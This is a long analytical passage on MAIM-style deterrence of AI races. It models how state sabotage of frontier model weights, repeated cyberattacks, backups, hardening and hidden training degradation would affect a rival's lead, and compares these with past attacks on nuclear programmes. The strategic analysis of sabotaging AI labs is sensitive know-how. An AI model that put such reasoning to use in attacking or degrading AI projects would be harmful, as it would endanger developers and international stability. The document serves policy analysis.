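All these estimates describe released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the American lead is longer than estimated. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. Delaney points out that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if its models were equally good, which matters a great deal if thousands of copies are to do AI research.

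An attack on weights also hits one project at a time, so a country can keep its lead if its other projects are close behind. In 祁's account of the new index, the best OpenAI and Google models each have 62 points, only three behind Anthropic's. If Anthropic lost every copy of its model, the United States would still be 15 points ahead of China. An attacker would have to destroy all three companies' weights at about the same time to end the US lead. This would change if one company had begun an intelligence recursion and left the other two far behind.

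An attack could also slow the attacker's own progress. A report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. One way to take them is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. 祁 gives more credit to Chinese engineering, especially better algorithms and more efficient training, but notes that American companies are trying to cut off this help.

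In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if the United States voluntarily slowed down. Destroying an American model would cause an involuntary slowdown. Suppose China is four months behind and American models account for half its pace. If those models disappeared, China would need eight months to catch up instead of four, so the developer whose model was destroyed could take twice as long to rebuild before China caught up. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers had already collected the outputs they needed or could use another American company's model.

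### How long a recursion would take

Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about how quickly an intelligence recursion would produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis believes it could take days to weeks, though Abecassis's essay gives no figure. They reply that most projections put it at months to years.

Disagreement about how long a recursion takes matters less than it seems for how long a delay must be. Suppose a recursion takes either state T months, and the rival can begin one L months after the target. Without an attack, the target finishes in month T and the rival in month L + T. If an attack stops the target for D months and it then resumes where it left off, it finishes in month T + D. The target still finishes first if D is less than L, whether T is two weeks or two years.

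T does change p, the chance of a successful attack. If an attacker needs two months to notice a recursion, confirm what it is and act, a three-week recursion would be over before the attack, and p would be zero. A year-long recursion would leave the attacker ten months to strike.

T also changes how much the winner gains. With a lead of three months and a three-week recursion, the target finishes before its rival has begun, which is the situation MAIM's supporters fear. With a year-long recursion, the rival is three-quarters of the way through its own when the target finishes, so second place may be tolerable. If W were 70 instead of 0 and p were 0.9, the threat of a twelve-month delay would lower the target's expected payoff by about 26, compared with 68 in the original example. The threat would then deter only if mutual restraint were worth more than about 74, which it might be when winning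 brings so little extra.

Delaney describes much the same trade-off from China's side. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time to respond, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China enough time. Threats of delay are most likely to work in that middle range, where an attacker has time to act and the target still has a lot to lose by coming second.

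If a recursion turned out to be too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would have states object to an earlier step and use inspections to detect it. This would raise p by giving the attacker more time. MIRI says that waiting for the recursion itself would mean reacting about as late as possible. But an earlier attack would rest on weaker evidence, so the target could more easily present it as unprovoked aggression.

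### Whether a month is becoming worth more

A project loses more research in a month's delay if AI has sped up its work. Reports from AI companies suggest that this speedup has begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

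These percentages don't measure how much faster research goes. As a rough estimate, if AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

| Share of work done by AI | Pace of research | One month is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | About 6 weeks at the old pace |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 4 months |
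| 90% | 10 times | 10 months |

At Anthropic's 26%, the gain in speed would be modest. The true figure could be lower, because people still supervised the work, or higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that people do. Progress toward that point may be uneven, and the parts of a project that still need people limit how fast the whole project can go. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

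Computing power is another limit, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Faster coding and analysis would not remove this limit.

So a month is probably worth somewhat more than it was a year ago, and could soon be worth much more. That raises the stakes of the race, V − W, but doesn't by itself make the target more likely to lose after an attack, because it affects the lead and the delay alike.

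The rebuild could take longer, though, because the target would have lost the AI models that were helping with its research. Suppose part of the rebuild is research that would take a month with their help. Without them, it would take about six weeks if AI had been doing 26% of the work, or ten months if AI had been doing 90%. Any older models that survived could shorten these times. A laboratory in the middle of recursive self-improvement could therefore face a much longer delay than today's training times suggest, at the point when a delay would do the most harm.

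### Cheaper retraining

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the computing needed for a rebuild. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 6^(t/12) over t months. A target that repeated a training run three months later would need about 36% less computing. With the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI used in its study of training runs, the reduction would be about 24%.

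Suppose a training run takes four months and an attacker destroys the finished model the day it ends. A new run can use everything the developer has learned since the first one began. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the new run would take about 2.2 months on the same chips. If the model had already been in use before the attack, replacing it would take less time.

The original run may also have been smaller than outsiders assume. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their computing have typically been too high. If 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, ran at 40% of that speed, they would do 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Testing, later refinement and securing the system after an attack would take more time.

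These savings shorten the rebuild but do not shorten the lead by as much, because a lead measured in months already reflects the rival's use of better algorithms. If retraining takes one to three months and the American lead is three to eight months, the United States would usually still be ahead after rebuilding. Current conditions are therefore closer to the three-month case in the original example than to the twelve-month case.

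A recursion would further reduce the computing needed to replace old models. If it made algorithmic progress ten times faster, one month would bring ten months' worth of improvement. The target could then retrain the model it started with using less than a quarter of the original computing, as long as it had saved the new algorithms elsewhere. It would need more computing to restore the better models it had built since.

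### An attacker that is far behind

Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. But if Russia were America's only rival, q would be close to 1, because Russia could not catch up during a rebuild. With the original values, racing would be worth 96. To bring it below 40, Russia would have to raise the direct loss c from 5 to at least 75. Retraining a model costs far less than three-quarters of the value of winning the race, so Russia would have to threaten harm outside the AI project.

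China's presence makes a Russian attack more dangerous for the United States, because Russia can destroy an American model and China can use the months that follow. The American lead over its closest competitor determines q, whoever carries out the attack, so American leaders might fear Russian sabotage as much as Chinese sabotage.

Russia couldn't offer the United States much in return for halting its AGI project. Russia has no leading project to give up and can't promise that China will hold back. If China kept racing, an American halt would be worth about 0 in the model. Russia might attack anyway to postpone the day when it faced a much stronger America, but the threat of an attack would probably not change the American decision.

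### An attacker that stops its own project too

The threat is ineffective if an attacker close behind the target has decided to stop or continue its own AI project whatever the target does. If the attacker gives up AI development, nobody will overtake the target during a rebuild, so q is again close to 1 and racing is worth 96, compared with 40 for mutual restraint. If the attacker goes on racing, a long delay can make the target lose the race, but the target gains nothing by stopping.

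The threat of a twelve-month delay works in the original example because the attacker matches the target's choice to stop or race.

| Attacker's own project | Value of racing | Value of holding back | Target's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues whatever the target does | 32 | 0 | Race |
| Stops whatever the target does | 96 | 40 | Race |
| Stops only if the target stops | 32 | 40 | Hold back |

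The target has to believe this promise of restraint. Suppose it thinks there is a chance x that the attacker will secretly continue, leaving the target with nothing. Holding back is then worth 40(1 − x), which falls below 32 once x exceeds 20%. Above that level, the year-long delay in this example no longer changes the target's decision. Delaney says that without reliable verification, each side is under pressure to break an agreement before the other does.

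The attacker would also have to keep its own project ready to restart, and from outside, a project on standby may look much like one that never stopped. If the target refused to hold back, the attacker would have to sabotage it while continuing to develop its own AI. Delaney thinks that combination would probably lead the United States to escalate. An American counterattack on Chinese models could then delay China by as many months as the United States had lost.

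## Whether attacks on weights could be repeated against a defender who adapts

An attacker that has destroyed a model once will usually find it harder to do so again. The target learns from the loss that it had a weakness, so its staff will look for that weakness, repair it and probably find others. The 80% chance of success in the earlier examples may therefore hold only for the first attempt.

### Why access gets used up

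A state can rarely reuse a cyberattack the way it can use the same type of bomb on a rebuilt building, because cyberattacks depend on flaws or oversights that the owner would fix if it knew about them. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in both degree and kind because their ability to do harm is so temporary. How long that ability lasts depends on the flaw, the attacker's access to the target's systems, the payload (the part that does the damage), and who is attacking and defending.

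Smeets concludes that the short life of cyberweapons favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing them. It may also explain why states have used cyberweapons so much less than tools for spying. Spies can keep using the same way into a system until someone notices, but deleting a model is certain to be noticed.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) distinguishes two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that a capability will still work next year if the attacker uses it now. Persistence is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it unused. Persistence can be very high: in one study the paper cites, only 3–5% of the flaws found in two popular web browsers were independently rediscovered over three years. Stealth is normally lower, though in another study attacks through previously unknown flaws still lasted 312 days on average.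 Those attackers had mostly tried to stay hidden, whereas a defender would probably notice within minutes that a frontier model had been deleted. The Stealth of such an attack must therefore be close to zero for the flaw it used.

### How quickly the odds fall

A state may know of more than one flaw, so its chance of success needn't fall to zero after the first attack. Suppose each success costs the target 4 months, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and each later attempt has a fraction f of the chance of the one before. The expected total delay, in months, is

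4 × 0.8 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 3.2 / (1 − f).

This comes to 6.4 months if f is 0.5 and 32 months if f is 0.9. Much of the dispute about repeatable attacks is over the value of f.

| f | Chance that the fifth attempt succeeds | Expected delay, unlimited attempts | Expected delay, four attempts | Expected delay still to come after the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.2 months | 3.2 months | 0 months |
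| 0.25 | 0.3% | 4.3 months | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 0.5 | 5% | 6.4 months | 6.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 0.75 | 25% | 12.8 months | 8.8 months | 9.6 months |
| 0.9 | 52% | 32 months | 11.0 months | 28.8 months |

The figure of 32 months is a little misleading, because reaching it would take many attempts and the race may end first. An attacker that could strike every six months would have four attempts in two years. The expected delay would then be 11 months at f = 0.9 and 6 months at f = 0.5, a much smaller difference.

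The last column matters most for coercion, because only harm still to come can change a government's mind. If f is 0.5, the first attack uses up half of the threat. In the earlier example, where mutual restraint was worth 40 to the target, no delay could deter the target unless the attack had a better than 57% chance of success. The second attempt has only a 40% chance if f is 0.5, while the first four attempts all exceed 57% if f is 0.9.

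An expected delay of six months, which is Delaney's threshold, requires f to be at least 0.47, and a delay of a year requires 0.73. Nobody has measured f for attacks on weights. The formula also oversimplifies by treating successes and failures alike. A failed attempt may leave the odds unchanged if nobody notices it, but if the staff catch it, they may learn as much as they would from a successful one, without losing any work.

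### Saving the best chance for later

Because using access tends to destroy it, an attacker has to choose its moment. Axelrod and Iliev treat this as a trade-off between striking often and striking when it counts. Each year the attacker learns what is at stake, and it strikes only if the stakes reach a threshold it has chosen. Let u be the chance that they reach it in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w the present value of a gain of 1 next year. With Stealth S and Persistence P, the access is worth

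uG / [1 − wP + uw(P − S)].

In their illustration, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes and w is 0.9. If P is 0.8 and S is 0.4, the attacker does best to strike on a 3 or higher, which makes the access worth 5.77. Striking every year would make it worth 5.47, and waiting for a 6 only 2.94, because the target may well fix the flaw before a 6 comes up.

An attacker has more reason to wait when the stakes are occasionally very high. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold by the same formula would be 8, or 16 if S were only 0.1. An AI race is probably closer to this case, since destroying a model at the start of an intelligence recursion may be worth far more than destroying it a year earlier.

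A state with one good way into a rival's laboratory therefore has reason to save it. The mild sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja want attackers to begin with, as a warning, may use up the access that a later attack would need. The earlier finding that a campaign of repeated attacks does best to begin early holds only for an attacker with several ways in. A year without visible attacks is also little evidence that a target is secure, and Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when little is at stake.

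One of Axelrod and Iliev's cases is a trade embargo. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, stopped selling them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used a very powerful threat on a minor dispute and could not coerce its customers that way again.

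The threat of Chinese rare-earth restrictions was dismissed too early. China restricted exports again in 2025, and some foreign manufacturers still depended on them enough to run short. A victim may know its weakness and still not pay to remove it, so f may be higher than the one-time-use argument implies. But rare-earth mines and refineries take years to build, whereas an AI developer can repair most software flaws in days or weeks.

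### Campaigns instead of single attacks

Some scholars reject the picture of states saving up cyberattacks and using them rarely. In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017) argue that states are in constant contact in cyberspace, and that the United States should operate persistently instead of holding back and reacting. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* (Harknett and Smeets, 2020) describes campaigns of linked operations as the usual form of cyber competition. A campaign can last for years, involve several groups and hit many victims. In the article's example, a state stole missile-defence designs from companies in different countries, and together these thefts let it leap ahead in its own programme.

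Smeets contributed to both arguments, which suggests that they are compatible. Each tool may soon stop working while the campaign continues with others. For a state with many tools, f depends on how widely the target repairs its defences after each attack. Suppose the attacker has three separate ways in, each with an 80% chance of working. If the target fixes only the flaw it has just discovered, the three attacks cause an expected delay of 9.6 months. If each attack leads to an overhaul that halves the remaining attacks' chances of success, the expected delay is 5.6 months.

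The record of long espionage campaigns is still weak evidence that attacks on weights could continue. Axelrod and Iliev observe that victims often discovered Chinese espionage, and that it could go on because many of them had poor defences or had not installed available patches. In a study they cite, about 30% of publicly disclosed flaws remained unpatched a month later. A spying campaign can move to whichever company is careless, but a campaign against a model has to get through the same organisation's defences repeatedly, just after that organisation has lost its most valuable asset and has a strong reason to pay for better security.

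The theory of persistent campaigns also gives little support to deterrence. In C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), Harknett says that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, while cyberspace is "an environment of constant action". A summary published by IDA, an American defence research institute, contrasts persistence, which works by carrying out operations, with threats to use force. In Schelling's terms, persistence is closer to brute force than to coercion. If Fischerkeller and Harknett are right, a state could keep slowing its rival's AI project for years without ever persuading it to stop.

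### Copies the attacker cannot reach

Keeping another copy is the cheapest protection against losing a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The data needed to resume a half-finished training run take up several times as much space, but storing them still costs almost nothing compared with the run. An intruder on the network cannot delete a copy on a drive that the developer keeps disconnected.

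How well the copies are separated matters more than how many there are. Suppose a developer has three online copies and an attacker has an 80% chance of reaching each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all three 51% of the time. If the same staff and software control them all, the figure is closer to 80%. Adding an offline copy that the attacker has an independent 5% chance of reaching lowers the chance of losing everything to at most 4%.

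An offline copy also shortens the delay from each attack, even if the developer never finds out how the attacker gets in. If the developer makes a copy every two weeks, an attack that destroys everything else sets the developer back by up to two weeks of training, plus the time needed to clean its systems. If each attack caused a total delay of half a month and f were still 0.9, unlimited attacks would cause an expected delay of 4 months instead of 32.

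Backups protect a developer less during a recursion, because at ten times the normal pace of research, a backup two weeks old is missing about five months of ordinary work. The developer could copy the model more often, but an offline copy is not fully offline during a transfer. More copies also give thieves more chances to steal it, so a laboratory that fears espionage may prefer to keep very few. It could encrypt the copies and store the keys elsewhere, but losing the keys would then be as bad as losing the copies.

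### Isolation, hardening and state protection

Isolation protects systems that a developer has to keep running. When Iranian hackers attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, they damaged 30,000 workstations. According to Axelrod and Iliev, the damage did not reach the systems that ran the company's critical infrastructure, because those were on separate networks, and the clean-up took four days.

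RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes much stricter security for AI. Finished models would run in special buildings divided into separate compartments, with hardware that lets data pass in only one direction and software whose key properties have mathematical proofs. RAND says developers could build these data centers today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. The design protects models in use, but a research laboratory's models are much harder to isolate because hundreds of people and many experimental programs need some access to them.

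Governments could help protect laboratories, as they already help protect power grids and banks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. One of its reasons is that only a handful of companies build the models that other industries rely on, so a flaw in one model can spread to the software built on it.

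Mueller describes a defender's wider options in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A state can stop attacks before they arrive, hide or disguise what it wants to protect, make it harder to damage, or prepare to recover quickly. It can also try to disable the attacker's means of attack first, which risks escalation. Most defensive measures work whatever the rival does, because they don't depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat.

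A spare copy of the weights is just as useful even if the attacker is unknown, which is an advantage over retaliation when the attack is small. A government has to know who attacked it before it can punish anyone, and its nuclear weapons are unlikely to deter a limited or ambiguous operation.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare the country to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AGI race or slow it down. They want the United States to have as many options as possible however the race turns out.

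Mazarr calls a similar proposal Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would disperse, conceal and defend its own projects in case the promise failed. It would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and improve its intelligence on Chinese programmes. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike could not prevent retaliation, while MAIM would keep first strikes possible. The analogy is imperfect for weights, because a model that survives an attack is not in itself a means of retaliation, but the attacker still loses most of what it hoped to gain.

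### What protection costs

Most of the burden of defensive measures falls before any attack, as Mueller points out, and part of it is slower work. If tight security slows a 12-month project by 10%, the project finishes about 1.3 months late, whether or not anyone attacks. The measures are still worthwhile if they reduce f from 0.5 to 0, because that saves an expected 3.2 months. If the slowdown exceeds about 21%, the target loses more time to security than it saves, and an attacker could delay the project just by appearing likely to attack.

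The people who most want to win the race will be the least willing to accept this slowdown. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that competition is already leading companies to neglect safety and security, and Mueller expects powerful private firms to resist measures that make them less efficient unless they see the need. So f may be higher in practice than against a government that took every sensible precaution. But developers have much less reason to neglect measures that hardly slow them down, such as keeping a backup on a disconnected drive.

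An AI project also has many parts to protect, and Mueller says that protecting most of them may achieve little if the attacker can choose one of the others. Chips, power supplies and staff all remain possible targets even if the weights are secure, but attacks on them do different kinds of damage. If every attack on the weights fails, an attack on the power supply may still cause a delay, probably with more risk of a wider conflict.

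Good defences may not end the attacks either. Mueller notes that making an attack unlikely to succeed discourages it only if trying is expensive, and some ways of attacking AI projects cost very little. If an attacker values a four-month delay at $1 billion and each attempt costs $1 million, any attempt with a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth making. If f is 0.5, that includes the first ten attempts, although the last seven together add less than a month to the expected delay. A government could therefore be right to continue its project even if its laboratory were constantly under attack.

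### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Under MAIM, states are meant to limit such hardening so that milder forms of sabotage stay possible. Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability as one way a state might reassure its rivals, but adds that a state cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability. Deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange in the United States, where the AI industry is large, partly redundant and mostly privately owned.

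A rule against hardening would also be harder to verify for weights than for data centres. Satellites can detect a bunker under construction, but no inspector could be confident that a developer had no spare hard drive in a safe. Each side would have to trust the other to leave its most valuable file without a proper backup, which either could make in an afternoon. Developers also keep backups to protect themselves against fires, criminals and ordinary mistakes. A rule against hardening might therefore preserve the threat to data centres for some time but do very little to preserve the threat to weights.

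Mueller finds resilience attractive partly because it threatens nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that it threatens a rival if it lets a state finish an intelligence recursion undisturbed. Who is right depends on whether the rival fears an attack or the finished AI, since a spare copy of the weights can't launch an attack but does bring the finished AI closer.

### Which way AI moves the odds

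AI helps attackers to find ways in and helps defenders to close them. The evidence from late 2026 shows both happening quickly.

In September, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That had changed by November, when Chismon and two colleagues published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) for the NCSC. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they had seen AI make attacks faster, more numerous, more persistent and cheaper since September. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*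 (2026) said that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

Cheaper and more persistent attacks mean more attempts, but not necessarily a higher f. The NCSC said in November that attackers were using no new weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. They were succeeding against organisations that had not taken basic security measures. This suggests that AI has raised the chance of success against careless targets, but it is weaker evidence about a laboratory that has just suffered an attack and repaired its defences. This assessment could change if AI let a state find a new weakness in such a laboratory within days of losing the last one.

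Defenders can prove mathematically that a program cannot misbehave in a specified way, as in the data centres that RAND proposes. This goes further than repairing one flaw at a time, or than testing, which covers only the cases someone tried. If AI made such proofs much easier to write, laboratories could protect far more of their software with them.

Proofs could lower f more than ordinary repairs do, because they rule out a whole class of flaws and leave the attacker no similar one to try next. But each proof covers only the property it was written to prove, for example that a program cannot crash with a memory error, and many intrusions don't need a flaw of that kind. Over the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, and Martin writes that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

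James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, expects any great advance in AI's ability to attack to be matched by one in its ability to defend, leaving the net effect unclear if both sides have equally good AI. But the two sides may not be equal in the cases that matter most here. A target with a long lead would have better AI than its attacker, so f would probably be lowest for the rival that most feared being left behind. A successful attack would partly reverse this advantage, because the target would have to secure its systems with older models after losing its best one, while the attacker's AI would be undamaged. A second attack might then be easier than the defender's repairs alone would suggest.

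AI may also change when attackers strike. Axelrod and Iliev found that the more effort people put into finding unknown flaws, the sooner any one flaw stops working and the less an attacker gains by waiting. In their die example, with Stealth at half of Persistence, cutting Persistence from 0.8 to 0.3 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, so the attacker strikes whatever the stakes. Record numbers of repairs could put states with access to a rival's laboratory in that position. They would have to use that access soon or lose it, perhaps long before they had good evidence that the rival's project was dangerous.

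### Open destruction and hidden damage

An attacker could keep its access longer by doing damage that nobody notices. Stuxnet, the best-known case of hidden sabotage, escaped detection for 17 months. Harknett and Smeets say in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* that a "slow-bleed" strategy is harder to detect than a "quick-stab" one. Sabotage that made a model train slightly worse than expected would look much like an ordinary disappointing result.

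Hidden damage is usually smaller, though. Suppose deleting a model delays the target by 4 months each time, but f is only 0.4 because the staff respond at once, while secretly degrading the model delays the target by 1 month each time and f is 0.85. Both campaigns have an expected total delay of 5.3 months, so secrecy gives the attacker more attempts but not necessarily more delay.

Secret damage can also get into the backups. If someone has been tampering with a model for three months, every copy made in that time may contain the fault. The target then has to go back to an older copy and confirm that it is clean. Keeping a long series of old copies limits the loss, but the staff could spend weeks deciding which to trust.

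Mueller considers attackers that expect to stay hidden very hard to deter with threats of punishment, because they have little reason to fear retaliation. Staying hidden also makes it hard for them to make threats of their own, since a government that thinks the damage was an accident has received no demand to comply with. To turn the damage into a threat, the attacker has to reveal at least that it was responsible. The target will then search its systems for the way in, and f will fall towards the value it would have had after open destruction. An attacker that came forward after a year of undetected sabotage could point to an impressive record, but it might lose the access that made the sabotage possible.

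## What attacks on nuclear programmes did to the states that suffered them

States have bombed, raided and hacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942. The victims' later behaviour is the closest historical evidence on whether a setback changes a government's mind. In September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to American efforts against Iran, the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites only once. Five months later, the United States joined Israel in a much longer war there, so we now have more evidence to judge the comparison by.

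A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in a reactor's fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the rare kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, usually in spinning machines called centrifuges. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium is generally the hardest part of building a bomb, so attackers mostly target reactors and enrichment plants.

### Sixteen attacks and a modest delay

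After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every case in which a state seriously considered one. Their 2011 study of the consequences covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They asked whether each attack had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb, and they looked separately at attacks in peacetime and in war.

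The peacetime attacks caused rather small delays. The wartime attacks achieved less, often because the bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Both countries had concentrated their facilities in one location. The finding that peacetime attacks achieved more therefore rests on two raids by the same air force, each against a single reactor that had not yet started up.

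The sample may also make attacks look more effective than they are, because states can choose not to attack when they expect to fail. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several attacks that states considered but did not carry out. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans for a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. The United States considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korean ones in 1994, but held back partly because of the likely military consequences. Attacks on well-defended or powerful states would probably have a worse record than the 16 that took place.

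Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that attacks caused delays when they came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is when the attacker has the least justification under international law. An attacker trying to stop an intelligence recursion would have the same problem.

### Iraq's Osirak reactor

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel had first tried to delay Iraq's nuclear work through diplomatic pressure, as Ford (2004) recounts in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. Iranian jets had also bombed the reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. After the Israeli raid, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme any further, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

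Scholars do not agree on how long the attack on Osirak delayed Iraq's progress towards a bomb, partly because they disagree about what Iraq would have done with the reactor. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. That programme was very inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

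Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, which summarises Braut-Hegghammer's research, political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best" and the reactor was badly suited to making one. Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not monitor. The raid therefore destroyed a reactor of limited military use, and it made Saddam Hussein's government more determined to get a bomb.

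Amos Yadlin, who flew in Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and later headed Israeli military intelligence, has argued that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes never fully resumed after they were attacked. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this. Iraq did give up on the reactor, but it turned to enriching uranium in secret, and UN inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how close it had come to a bomb.

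Osirak is therefore evidence that losing something valuable and slow to replace isn't enough to deter a state. It isn't conclusive, because Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988 and might have wanted a bomb for that reason anyway.

### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was still building, with North Korean help, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Fuhrmann writes that Syria then bulldozed the site, apparently to hide the reactor from inspectors. There seems to be no published estimate of how long the attack delayed Syria's programme. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried again, so Israel had no reason to repeat the attack.

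Syria is the best case for a one-off attack. It had a single important facility and depended on a foreign supplier, so replacing the facility would have been very expensive. The Belfer Center brief suggests that states at such an early stage may find the cost of rebuilding unacceptable and may struggle to find anyone willing to sell them the technology.

Syria could also give up without being seen to yield to a threat, because its government denied that the building was a reactor and Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Reluctance to be seen yielding is one of the usual obstacles to compellence. An AI developer whose weights had vanished might also be able to back down quietly by blaming a failed training run. But civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and it is impossible to separate its effects from those of the bombing.

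### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is closer to an attack on model weights because it was a covert cyberattack that left the target's buildings, staff and designs alone. The malware, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds. It probably broke about a thousand of them (the 11% that MIRI cites) in 2009 and 2010.

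The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Two scholars who examined the evidence in 2013 thought this estimate was too high. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, pointed out that Iran soon replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium. He considered the effect small and temporary for an operation that had required so much expertise and intelligence. Ivanka Barzashka, a specialist in arms control, called the evidence of any serious effect circumstantial. Iran's enrichment capacity had grown over the period, and the attack had made Iranians more careful about protecting their sites. Barzashka concluded that Stuxnet may even have benefited Iran overall.

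The attackers used several versions of Stuxnet, so in a sense they repeated the attack until security researchers exposed it in 2010. But we can learn little about threats from Stuxnet, because for most of the campaign the Iranians did not know that anyone was attacking them, and nobody was telling them how they could make it stop.

In April 2021, an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant and damaged centrifuges. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time, which leaves little further work to reach the roughly 90% that weapons usually need. Iran had accepted strict limits on enrichment in 2015 under an agreement that lifted sanctions in return. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran had begun exceeding the limits before the explosion, so sabotage was only one of its reasons for going further.

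### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only "a few months" (MPR News, *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back*, 2025). Other American officials later put it at about two years.

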